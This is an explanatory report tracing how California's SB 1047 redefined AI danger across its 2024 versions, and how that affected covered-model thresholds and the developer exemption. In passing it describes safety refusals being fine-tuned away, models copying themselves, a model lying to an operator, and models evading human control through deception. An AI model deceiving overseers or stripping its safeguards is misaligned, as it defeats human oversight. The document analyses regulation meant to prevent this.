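# How California's SB 1047 moved from "hazardous capability" to "critical harm" in 2024, and what that changed for developers

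## The bill, its versions and its two terms for danger

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the largest artificial intelligence models. It would have required the companies that train them to take precautions against mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and other disasters on that scale. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Both houses of the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so it never became law.

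In those eight months the Legislature published twelve official texts, or versions, of the bill. The early versions described the danger as a "hazardous capability" that a model might have. From June 20, the bill instead described it as a "critical harm", an outcome that a model might cause or enable.

Three outside groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they backed it from the start and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the bill in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, promising clear safety standards for "the handful of extremely large AI developers" and no new obligations for startups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, endorsed the bill in the same release.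 By April the opponents included Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of industry associations. The bill also covered cloud computing companies, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the two terms for danger mattered most in the duties on developers.

### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047's duties fell on developers of a "covered model", a category that excluded most AI models. The main test was the amount of computation used in training, and the bill set the threshold at 10^26 additions and multiplications, or a hundred million billion billion. Wiener's office estimated in February 2024 that training at that level would cost over $100 million and produce a system substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

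The introduced version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Without that provision, a developer with more efficient methods could have built an equally capable model that the bill didn't cover.

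The California Legislature's June 5 text (2024) removed the performance route and added a cost threshold. It covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Because computing gets cheaper, a training run of that size might one day cost $60 million, and the bill would not cover the resulting model. In July the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted a definition with the same two tests and with prices fixed at the start of training.

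The final text kept both tests and extended the bill to companies that build on someone else's model. Further training of a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have set the computing thresholds by regulation. The dollar thresholds would have stayed in the statute and risen with inflation.

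### Why so much hung on one definition

The bill used a model's size as a stand-in for its danger. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the bill was meant to burden only models with the potential for massive harm, but it is hard to write a rule that picks out exactly those. The drafters therefore used computing power to select the models and a definition of danger to determine what their developers had to do.

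In the February text, almost all of a developer's duties depended on the definition of hazardous capability. A developer who could reasonably rule out such a capability was exempt from most of them. Other developers had to adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan of protections and tests that addressed hazardous capabilities. They could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use those capabilities to cause a critical harm. Similar conditions governed the model's release, and developers had to report unauthorized use of a hazardous capability to the state as an incident. "Critical harm" was defined separately, but only by reference to the harms listed under hazardous capability. Amending the definition of hazardous capability could therefore change half a dozen duties without changing their wording.

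Three technical terms recur in these duties.

*Model weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it, which is why the bill treated their theft or escape as a safety incident.

*Fine-tuning* changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new data. It usually needs a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training. A company might fine-tune a general model on legal contracts, while someone else might use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusal to discuss weapons. The bill grouped fine-tuning with other "posttraining modifications", such as giving a model access to tools or removing its safeguards.

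*Capability testing* means running experiments to find out what a model can do. The February text required it after training but did not define it. In practice, testers give the model tasks, often after fine-tuning it or equipping it with tools to draw out abilities that ordinary use would not reveal. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better testers might have drawn the ability out.

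### The twelve versions

The California Legislature prints a new version of a bill whenever the bill's author, a committee or members on the floor amend it. The enrolled version is the text that both houses have passed and that goes to the governor. The right-hand column shows only the wording each version uses for danger.

| Version | Stage | Wording of danger |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Introduced in the Senate | "Hazardous capability" is the main term; "critical harm" points to its list |
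| March 20 | Senate, author's amendments | Definition unchanged |
| April 8 | Senate, after Judiciary Committee | Definition unchanged |
| April 16 | Senate, author's amendments | Definition unchanged; a model's autonomous behavior is an incident only if it raises the risk from a hazardous capability |
| April 30 | Senate, author's amendments | Definition unchanged |
| May 16 | Senate, after Appropriations Committee | Definition unchanged |
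| June 5 | Assembly, author's amendments | New basis of comparison: a covered model without an exemption; other "threats" must be "grave" |
| June 20 | Assembly, after Privacy Committee | "Critical harm", caused or enabled by a model, replaces "hazardous capability" |
| July 3 | Assembly, after Judiciary Committee | "Critical harm" remains the main term |
| August 19 | Assembly, after Appropriations Committee | "Critical harm" remains; developers owe "reasonable care" against it |
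| August 22 | Assembly floor | Final definition in place: harms "caused or materially enabled" by a model |
| September 3 | Enrolled | Same definition as August 22 |

The Legislature left the definition of hazardous capability unchanged for more than three months. The change to "critical harm" took place entirely in the Assembly, most of it in a single version of the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares the August 22 text with the enrolled text and shows the same definition of critical harm in both.

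The Senate approved the bill under both terms, first in May and again in August. According to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), three Senate committees approved the bill: Judiciary by 9 to 0 on April 2, Governmental Organization by 11 to 0 on April 23, and Appropriations by 5 to 0 on May 16. The full Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on May 21, when the term was still "hazardous capability." In the Assembly, the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee approved it by 8 to 0 on June 18, the Judiciary Committee by 9 to 1 on July 2, and the Appropriations Committee by 11 to 3 on August 15. The Assembly passed the critical-harm text by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day.

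Almost all the votes against the bill came after the June rewrite, but the timing does not show that the rewrite caused them, because much else in the bill changed that summer. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused only on the most expensive and largest models. He did not base the veto on the definition. The Legislature did not override the veto.

### How to read an amended bill

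Official prints of the bill strike through deleted words and set new ones in italics. Many online copies lose this formatting and run the old and new words together. One such copy of the April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) reads "a developer of that covered model shall may determine whether". The Legislature had replaced "shall" with "may", which turned a duty into an option.

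The marks can also make a renamed provision look like a new one. The April 16 print deletes the definition of "positive safety determination", the finding that released a developer from most duties, and inserts a definition of "limited duty exemption" several entries earlier. The two definitions share the same test almost word for word, so the Legislature had mostly renamed the mechanism. A comparison has to match clauses by what they do, regardless of their position or name.

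Each print shows changes only from the print just before it, so a reader who compared the enrolled bill with the August 22 version would see no sign that "hazardous capability" had ever been in the bill. The Legislative Counsel's digest, the summary at the head of each print, describes the bill but is not part of the proposed law. It can also be out of date. In the California Legislature's April 8 text (2024), the digest still has the title "Systems Act", although the first section had already changed to "Models Act".

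Dates also need some care, because an agreement to amend a bill comes before the amended text is published. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, said the new text would appear "in the coming days", and it appeared on August 19.

Besides the versions of the bill, there are committee analyses, which staff write for committee members before a hearing. They explain the bill, summarize each side's arguments and often describe amendments that the bill's author has agreed to make. For example, in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed the June 5 version "as proposed to be amended" for its hearing on June 18, two days before the new text came out.

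Such a memorandum is good evidence of what the drafters were trying to do, but it is not law, since legislators vote on the bill and not on the staff's account of it. For example, the computing threshold in the March 20 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", which, read literally, excluded models trained in 2025 from that test. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in a footnote in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) that the two words were left over from earlier drafting and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them. The April 8 version dropped them. If the March text had become law, a court might have consulted the footnote to interpret the threshold, but the statute would still have contained the words "in 2024".

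Analyses also paraphrase. The same Judiciary analysis opens by saying the bill would "prevent critical harms", about eleven weeks before "critical harm" became the bill's main term. Anyone who relied on that summary would date the change too early or conclude that the two terms had always meant the same thing.

### Which amendment did what

Between the February text and the enrolled one, the bill dropped the exemption for developers, changed the level of confidence required of them, and changed which office receives their statements. The new term for danger is the most visible change, but it does not necessarily explain the others.

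The dates only partly support that reading. The $100 million threshold was added on June 5, when the bill still referred to hazardous capabilities. On the same day, the bill stopped requiring a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and instead required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Neither change can be an effect of the June 20 wording. The negligence-law standard of reasonable care came in August, two months after the new term.

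The exemption is the hard case because the Legislature abolished it in the same June 20 version of the bill that made "critical harm" the main term. Since the two amendments came together, their effects can be separated only by reading the clauses themselves. For each duty, the test is whether a developer would have had to act differently if the Legislature had made every other amendment but kept the term "hazardous capability".

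## Hazardous capability in the February text

Section 22602(n) of the February text defined a hazardous capability as "the capability of a covered model to be used to enable" any of four listed harms, if the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model. The definition also included abilities that appeared only after outside experts modified the model.

### Whose capability, and used by whom

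Only a covered model could have a hazardous capability, so a smaller model did not qualify even if it could provide the same dangerous information about pathogens. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to this reliance on size, arguing that small models can be much riskier than large ones. The California Legislature's Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's letter in April.

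The phrase "to be used" defined the danger by what someone could do with the model, without specifying who. The definition covered both a terrorist cell and a lone student, and it set no minimum for how likely either was to try. The duties elsewhere in the bill were more specific about who might cause harm. Before training, a developer had to consider whether "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use a hazardous capability to cause harm. The corresponding duty before release mentioned only an individual. The bill therefore addressed a model acting on its own more fully before training than at release, although its list of harms included damage by an autonomous model.

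The definition used the verb "enable", which is weaker than "cause". It could cover a model that explained how to grow a bacterium, even though a person would have to release the bacterium to kill anyone. The model's help only had to open a way to the harm that would otherwise have been much harder to find.

### The four harms

The list ran:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
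- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
- at least $500 million of damage by an AI model that acts autonomously, in ways that would break California's Penal Code if a human did the same;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The weapons provision in the February text covered only "mass casualties" and set no number for them. A radiological device that closed a port for years but killed few people would not have qualified. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and supported the bill, asked for the provision to cover property damage too.

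For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, only financial damage counted, and the threshold was $500 million. An attack that shut down hospitals and led to many deaths but did $200 million of damage would not have met it. "Critical infrastructure" meant assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in California. Related incidents counted together, so fifty linked attacks costing $10 million each would have reached the threshold.

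The Future of Life Institute also wanted the $500 million threshold removed for both cyberattacks and autonomous crime, calling it remarkably high and very hard to assess in preliminary testing. The second objection is stronger. A tester can find out whether a model can break into a replica of a power company's control system, but estimating the damage in dollars means guessing which real systems share the weakness, how long they would stay down and what that would cost. The Legislature kept the threshold, including when it rewrote the list in June.

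Criminal law applies to people, so the item on autonomous models depends on whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Most crimes depend on what the offender knew or intended, but the February text did not specify the hypothetical human's state of mind. The California Legislature's June 5 text specified a human "with the necessary mental state" and required the conduct to cause bodily harm to a person, or theft of or harm to property.

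The commentator thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the mental-state wording a technical fix. A reader commenting on the post thought it might make the bill much broader, because almost any act is a crime with the right intention. The word "autonomously" limits that worry, though the reader doubted that anyone could define it precisely. A narrow definition would exclude a model that lied to a human operator to get a switch thrown, while a broad one might include a model that merely gave someone information.

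The fourth item was a catch-all for harms of any type that were comparable in severity to the other three. It mattered for cases that fell just outside those three, such as the hospital attack above. Early coverage was often imprecise about these limits. MultiState's *California's Focus on AI Development*, a policy newsletter from February 2024, described the definition as covering models that could enable mass casualties or otherwise $500 million of damage, but the list was narrower. If a human fraudster used a covered model to steal $600 million from investors, the theft would involve no weapon, no attack on infrastructure and no autonomous model. It would count only if it also threatened public safety and security on a scale comparable to the other three.

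### Abilities that appear only after modification

Under paragraph (2), a dangerous ability counted even if it "would not manifest but for" fine-tuning and other post-training modifications by third-party experts who set out to demonstrate it. Suppose a model cannot carry out a cyberattack in its released form because it cannot run programs. A security firm connects it to a terminal and hacking tools, and it then takes over a simulated power grid. If an attack of that kind could do $500 million of damage and would be much harder without such a model, the model had a hazardous capability before the firm connected the tools.

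The rule in the February text specified who made the modifications and why, but it did not limit the resources they could use. This was a weakness because the bill's definition of post-training modification included further training. With enough of it, experts could teach a large model so much that an ability came from their work and not from the original developer's. The June 5 text set a limit indirectly, by providing that a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original computing power was no longer a derivative of the original. Paragraph (2) itself did not change, but a developer could have argued from the new limit that an ability requiring that much extra training belonged to a different model.

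### Danger as a property

Under the February text, a model could have a hazardous capability even if safeguards made it less likely to cause harm.

A covered model could therefore have a hazardous capability before it hurt anyone, even on the day its training ended, with no users and no dangerous output on record. Senator Wiener's argument for the bill depended on this. In press remarks quoted by MultiState, he said that for extreme hazards it is "far preferable to put protections in place before those risks occur" than to try to catch up.

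Opponents disliked the same feature, and Chamber of Progress complained that the bill forced developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The complaint has more force against a capability than it would against an injury, because an injury leaves evidence, while a capability that nobody has used has to be inferred from tests. Wiener answered, in a response printed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that testing was the only way to find out whether a model had such a capability. He wrote that models of early 2024 did not yet have hazardous capabilities, but that safety tests by developers and outside auditors had shown warning signs that substantially larger models might. That answer supports a duty to test, but gives less support to the view that the tests of the time could determine whether a model had a hazardous capability.

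The bill also deliberately treated a model's hazardous capability as separate from its safeguards. A developer's safety and security protocol had to give reasonable assurance either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms from the exercise of one. The second option made it lawful for a model to have a hazardous capability, though this brought duties with it. The Frontier Model Division would even have run confidential forums where developers shared practices for managing such models. *Thoughts on SB 1047* likewise judged a model's danger "in the absence of sufficient safeguards".

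### A model that refuses

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the bill's threshold. The training data include a great deal of microbiology, and the trained model can correct the mistakes that would stop an amateur from growing and spreading a dangerous pathogen. The company then trains it further to refuse such requests. Testers ask in hundreds of different ways and get nothing useful.

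Next the company gives a copy of the model to outside biologists and engineers. They fine-tune it on a small set of examples in which the model answers such questions. It then stops refusing and gives the help it could have given before the refusal training. In this example, that help would make a mass-casualty attack much easier.

Under section 22602(n), the model has had a hazardous capability all along, even while it was refusing every request. The definition of post-training modification included "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse", so paragraph (2) covers what the outside team did. The company cannot use the refusals to prove that the model lacks the capability.

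The company can still rely on the model's refusals as a safeguard if it guards the weights and controls how customers fine-tune the model, because the public can then use only the version that refuses. If it publishes the weights, anyone with modest skill can repeat what the outside team did, and the company needs some other protection.

If the experts removed the refusals and found only what any textbook contains, the model would have no hazardous capability, because the harm would be no harder to cause without the model. A refusal looks the same whether it blocks dangerous help or textbook material, which is why the drafters based the test on what the model could do without its refusals.

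The example is realistic about how little effort the modification takes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the AI company's rules for its own models, judged that developers' safety training could "almost certainly be fine-tuned away" for less than 1 percent of the cost of training. In June 2024, the California Legislature's Assembly Privacy Committee gave a rougher figure, citing OpenAI as saying that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put that at about 200,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, some 65 million times as many. The committee warned that the leak might be unreliable, and a change in behavior is not always a loss of safeguards. Even so, the gap is so large that a big error in either number would not close it.

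### Critical harm as a pointer

Because a hazardous capability causes harm only when someone uses it, the February text also needed a term for the resulting harm. Subdivision (g) defined "critical harm" as a harm listed in paragraph (1) of subdivision (n).

The February text defined critical harm by referring to the list of harms in its definition of hazardous capability. The reference covered only the list, but not the words before it about enabling a harm and how difficult the harm would be to cause without a covered model. On a literal reading, an event such as a nerve-gas attack with mass casualties was therefore a critical harm whether or not an AI model had a part in it.

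The duties made the connection to the model, usually by using "hazardous capability" and "critical harm" together. Two of the duties before release, however, already referred only to critical harm. The developer had to stop people from using the model to create a derivative model that was then used to cause a critical harm, and had to place reasonable requirements on developers of derivative models for the same purpose.

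In its analysis, the Assembly Privacy Committee objected that the bill "alternated between" hazardous capability and critical harm, and that critical harm "simply pointed to" hazardous capability. Its amendments, shown in the marked-up text attached to the analysis, moved the list of harms under critical harm and deleted the definition of hazardous capability and the rule on modification by outside experts.

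### Precedents from 2023

The February wording resembles several documents from the previous autumn. Anthropic's policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI safety levels loosely based on biosafety levels for laboratories. A model reached level 3 if access to it might substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with using search engines and textbooks. It also reached level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help, which Anthropic defined as a 50 percent success rate on a set of test tasks.

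The policy counted abilities that a model had immediately and those that cheap modification could bring out. It defined the level by a model's "underlying knowledge and abilities", regardless of its safety features. Those features mattered at the next stage, when Anthropic would decide whether to deploy the model and expert testers would attack it with its protections switched on. SB 1047 similarly used a model's capability to determine whether duties applied, then its safeguards to determine whether the developer had met them.

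OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also from 2023, similarly recorded two risk levels for each model, one before mitigations and one after. A hazardous capability corresponds roughly to the risk level before mitigations.

The federal government's version appeared in the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with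 technical safeguards against such uses. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Biden Administration, October 2023 | SB 1047, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Serious risk"; no figures | Mass casualties from weapons, or $500 million of specified damage |
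| Modifications that count | Those costing under 1 percent of training | Easy ones | Any that third-party experts make to demonstrate the ability |
| Expected attacker | At first, groups without a state's resources | Non-experts, in the weapons example | Anyone |
| Effect of safeguards on the definition | Almost none | None | None |

Three of these differences would have mattered to a developer. The bill's money threshold was several hundred times lower than Anthropic's. Its rule on modification was looser than either precedent's, which covered only cheap or easy changes. The executive order's test was performance at tasks, which a laboratory can measure directly, while the bill's test was the size of the resulting harm. The order's example of a model that deceives its overseers had no direct counterpart in the bill, where the nearest item required $500 million of damage from autonomous crime.

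The record only partly shows how much the drafters took from these documents. The California Senate Judiciary Committee confirmed that the bill used the order's computing threshold and called the bill's safety provisions "generally aligned" with the order's focus. For the definition of hazardous capability, the only evidence of borrowing is resemblance. The closest matches are that the definition includes abilities brought out by modifying a model and that safeguards do not affect whether a model qualifies. Both features appear in the order and in Anthropic's policy, but the $500 million figure appears in neither document.

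### The June 5 circle

In the February text, a positive safety determination depended on the absence of a hazardous capability, but the definition of hazardous capability did not depend on the determination. By June the determination had become the limited duty exemption, and the California Legislature's June 5 text defined hazardous capability and the exemption in terms of each other. A hazardous capability now meant the capability to enable a listed harm that would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption". A covered model qualified for the exemption if its developer could provide reasonable assurance that it had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one.

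A simple case shows the trouble. Suppose that only one covered model exists and that its help would make a biological attack much easier.

The first case assumes that the model does not qualify for the exemption. The attack would be much harder without the model, so the model has a hazardous capability and cannot qualify. The assumption is therefore consistent with the definitions.

If the model does qualify for an exemption, then no covered model lacks one, and removing every covered model without an exemption removes nothing. The attacker still has the model and the attack is no harder, so the model has no hazardous capability. It therefore qualifies, and this assumption is consistent too.

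The same facts support opposite answers about hazardous capability only when the model is dangerous. If a model gives an attacker no real help, taking it away never makes the attack harder, so it has no hazardous capability under the definitions.

A court would be unlikely to accept the reading that lets the dangerous model through. The sensible way to avoid the circularity is to take models in order, count those already exempt as part of the baseline, and judge each new model by what it adds. thezvi read the amendment in roughly that way, as a comparison with someone who has access to anything short of the state of the art, and welcomed it. The February text had compared a model with a world that had no covered models at all, not even harmless ones that everybody might be using by then. The circularity was a side effect of fixing that baseline, and it lasted fifteen days, until the June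 20 rewrite.

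## The exemption for models shown to lack a hazardous capability

A developer could avoid most of SB 1047's duties by finding that its model had no hazardous capability. The bill first called this finding a "positive safety determination" and, from April 16, 2024, a "limited duty exemption". Developers made the finding themselves. They had to send a signed certification to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, but did not have to wait for its approval.

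Under the February text of SB 1047, a developer could claim the exemption only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing a reasonable margin for safety and for later modifications. A model that fell just short of enabling a mass-casualty attack would not have qualified, nor would one that customers could bring up to that level with fine-tuning or added tools. The June 5 text lowered the standard to reasonable assurance.

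A developer that met the standard did not need a safety and security protocol, a way to shut the model down, safeguards before release or an annual certification. It still had to publish its prices if it sold access to the model, tell employees about their whistleblower rights, and report safety incidents. By April 8 the California Legislature had narrowed the reporting duty so that the theft of an exempt model's weights no longer counted as an incident.

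### Clearing a model before training

Under the February text, every developer had to decide before training a new covered model whether it could clear it. The developer first had to incorporate all "covered guidance": guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and from the Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practices and published standards. It could then clear the planned model by comparing it with another one. The new model had to be on course to score lower, on every relevant benchmark, than either of these:

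- a model too small for the bill to cover that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities;
- a model that already had a positive safety determination.

The first comparison would rarely have helped, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations usually outperforms smaller ones. A developer might have used it for a very large model trained only on weather records, or one trained inefficiently. The second would have mattered more. Once one company had cleared a strong model, any company training a weaker one could have relied on that result, and only companies training the most capable models would have had to prove safety without a comparison. Repeated comparisons could not have exempted increasingly capable models, since each newly cleared model had to score below the one it relied on.

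The exemption was weak because benchmarks mostly measure general ability, while a hazardous capability can be narrow. Suppose a company trains a covered model mainly on microbiology papers. It scores below a cleared model in mathematics, programming and law, but is better at helping someone grow a pathogen. If none of the relevant benchmarks tests that skill, the microbiology model passes.

By April 8 the Legislature had added a second condition, that the new model must not have greater general capability than the one it was compared with. This would have prevented a developer from exempting a strong model that happened to do badly on the usual tests, but the microbiology model would have met the condition because its general capability is lower too. The developer might still have failed to meet the definition, which required ruling out the hazardous capability itself, but the clause on comparisons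 could be read to mean that a favorable comparison was enough.

On June 5 the California Legislature changed the condition to "an equal or lesser general capability". The two wordings differ when neither model is clearly more capable, such as when one is better at science and the other at programming. Such a model does not have greater capability than the other, but its capability is also hard to call equal or lesser. The same version removed benchmarks from the definition of a covered model. The comparison clause had referred to that definition for its list of relevant benchmarks.

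### Clearing a model after training

A company building the strongest model in the world had nothing stronger to compare it with. It could still train the model, but all of the bill's duties applied. Before training, it had to protect the weights from theft, build a way to shut the model down, and adopt a safety and security protocol that named the tests it would run and the results the model needed to pass.

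When training ended, the developer had to do capability testing "sufficient to determine" whether it could make a positive safety determination. If the results supported one, it had to send the Frontier Model Division its reasons, methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after the model's release. It was then exempt from the same duties as a developer that had cleared its model before training.

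The exemption was the main way to comply for developers who publish their weights, because others can remove the safeguards from their models. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* said developers could open-source any covered model if they tested it and reasonably determined that it lacked the specified hazardous capabilities.

### From a duty to an option

The bill's author amended the exemption twice in committee, on March 20 and April 16, according to FastDemocracy's bill history. The April 16 version, published by the California Legislature, renamed the exemption finding and let developers go straight to the protocol without deciding before training whether a model qualified. After training, developers still had to test any model without an exemption.

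| Version | Decision before training | Comparison required | Treatment of honest errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Compulsory | Lower scores on all relevant benchmarks | No special rule |
| April 8 | Compulsory | Lower scores, and no greater general capability | Protected if reported within 30 days of the end of training |
| April 16 | Optional | Same | Same, and a reported error no longer makes the finding "unreasonable" |
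| June 5 | Optional | Equal or lesser general capability | Same 30-day rule |
| June 20 | Exemption abolished | None | None |

Opponents thought the April change was cosmetic. In a May 8 letter published by the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and nine other associations called it "a distinction without a difference". They correctly pointed out that the two definitions matched and that a developer without an exemption had the same duties as before. But the amendment did remove one task, since a company that expected to fail the exemption test no longer had to work through it before training. The company still had to implement all the covered guidance.

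The letter also said that nobody could tell how close to a hazardous capability was too close, or what counted as a reasonable margin for safety. By then the bill partly addressed this by requiring the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on the exemption's thresholds and benchmarks by July 1, 2026, and to update it at least every two years. Developers seeking an exemption before the guidance came out would have had to judge the margin themselves.

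### When the developer was wrong

The February text had no special rule for honest mistakes. It provided only that relying on an "unreasonable" determination did not relieve a developer of its duties. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, or weaknesses in its tests.

A risk was reasonably foreseeable if someone else had identified it by the time the developer released its model. That could be another developer of a comparable model, a government body such as the Frontier Model Division, or an independent testing organization that one of those bodies had cited. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding so, read literally, it held a company responsible for a danger that a competitor had noted only in an internal report. The timing was also hard on developers, because they made their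 judgment before training, perhaps a year before release, but the clause tested it against what others knew at release.

The March 20 version added protection for errors made in good faith. A developer still complied with the rules on clearing a model before training if it reported its error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties for models that had not been cleared. The bill did not define good faith.

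At first the protection covered only the rules on making the determination, so the Attorney General could still have argued that the determination was unreasonable and that the developer should have had a protocol throughout training. The April 16 version closed this gap by providing that a determination resulting from a reported good-faith error was not unreasonable.

### A model slightly weaker than a cleared one

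Suppose the April 16 version is law. One company has trained a model called Alder with 4 × 10^26 operations, tested it and obtained an exemption. A second company plans to train a model called Birch with 3 × 10^26 operations.

The second company runs small trial versions of Birch and uses them to forecast Birch's scores on ten relevant benchmarks. The forecasts are below Alder's scores on all ten, and the company has no reason to think that Birch will be more capable in general. It consults the applicable guidance and files a certification with the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. The bill requires the certification to give the basis for the decision, so the company names Alder and explains its forecasts. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* explained that perjury requires a statement the signer knew to be false, so an honest forecast that proves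 wrong is not perjury.

The company can now train Birch without a protocol or a shutdown capability. It also does not have to test Birch afterward, because the testing duty applied only to models without an exemption. The 30-day rule therefore depended on tests that the bill did not require of exempt models.

Suppose the company tests Birch anyway. Training ends on March 1, and by March 20 the results show that Birch beats Alder on two of the ten benchmarks. The certification was wrong, though nobody has found anything dangerous. The company reports the error by March 31, stops running Birch and puts the missing protections in place, including a protocol. It can then run the protocol's tests and may obtain an exemption, this time based on evidence from the finished model.

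Suppose instead that the March tests show Birch can help an amateur make a weapon that kills large numbers of people, and that this would be much harder without such a model. The company takes the same steps, but Birch cannot qualify for an exemption. The company needs safeguards against that use before releasing Birch, and it must not release the model if an unreasonable risk remains.

Alder is now in doubt as well, because it scored, or was supposed to score, higher than Birch on all ten benchmarks and so may have the same ability. The bill had no procedure for reopening an exemption when a weaker model turned out to be dangerous. If Alder's developer had not yet released it, the discovery would count as a risk that another developer had identified, which could make it unreasonable to keep relying on the exemption. The discovery would not count as such a risk if Alder had already been released.

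The hardest case is a discovery in May, after the 30 days have passed. If others had already identified the danger when the company released Birch, the exemption was unreasonable and the company should have met the full duties all along. For a first violation, the bill allowed a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, or up to $20 million on a $200 million model. If nobody had identified the danger, the company's mistake was reasonable and the bill did not expressly end the exemption. The better reading is that the exemption still ended, because the definition required that the developer "can" exclude a hazardous capability, which the company could not do after the May tests.

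### The Chamber of Commerce's catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to determine whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, but could not test the model until they had trained it. The Chamber argued that this put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevented them from training frontier models at all.

The technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2024) similarly objected that the bill required a determination before a model's capabilities were "even truly knowable". It concluded that achieving a positive safety determination appeared effectively impossible.

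The Chamber's conclusion does not follow from the bill, as the Senate Judiciary Committee explained in April. The bill required a developer to "determine whether it can make" a positive safety determination, not to make one. A developer that could not make one could still train its model after putting the protections in place, and the committee expected most developers to be in that position.

Yet after the hearing, the Chamber's own news service reported that the bill would require developers "to make a positive safety determination" before training (CalChamber, 2024). The May letter opened with the same description, although the determination was optional by then and the letter called the exemption "permissive" a few paragraphs later. The Chamber was still making the catch-22 argument in June.

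A narrower version of the objection is sound. Before training, a developer at the frontier had almost no way to obtain an exemption, because the comparison needed a stronger model that someone had already cleared. Even a company following behind had to forecast its results, which is difficult. In defending the computing threshold, Senator Wiener told the Senate committee that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used in training, but that its performance on any single task is less predictable. A forecast that Birch will be weaker than Alder on average may therefore be quite reliable, but a forecast that it will be weaker on all ten benchmarks is less so. Birch's ability to help with a particular weapon is also harder to forecast, because that is a single task.

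A developer without an exemption also had to judge risk in advance, because it could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. This was easier to judge than whether a model qualified for the exemption. The developer could count on measures it controlled, such as securing the weights and withholding the model until it had finished testing, so it did not need to know exactly what the model would be able to do.

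### Why the Assembly committee abolished the exemption

In its analysis for the June 18 hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed abolishing the exemption, and the June 20 version of the bill removed it. The committee quoted the Chamber's catch-22 argument at length and agreed that developers were in an impossible position. It also argued that exempting some advanced models entirely made little sense, because the bill rested on the idea that such models were inherently risky above a certain computing threshold.

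The first reason was weak, because the text before the committee said a developer "may" decide before training whether its model qualified, and it offered another route after training. If the committee was worried only about judging models that did not yet exist, it could have deleted the comparison route and kept the exemption for models that passed their tests.

Even without the exemption, developers still had to make judgments about models that did not yet exist. The committee's amendments required a developer to write a protocol before training that provided reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

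The second reason is a better argument, but it is hard to reconcile with how Wiener, the bill's author, had explained the threshold. He used size only to decide when developers should start testing, so by his reasoning the bill should exempt a large model that passes its tests.

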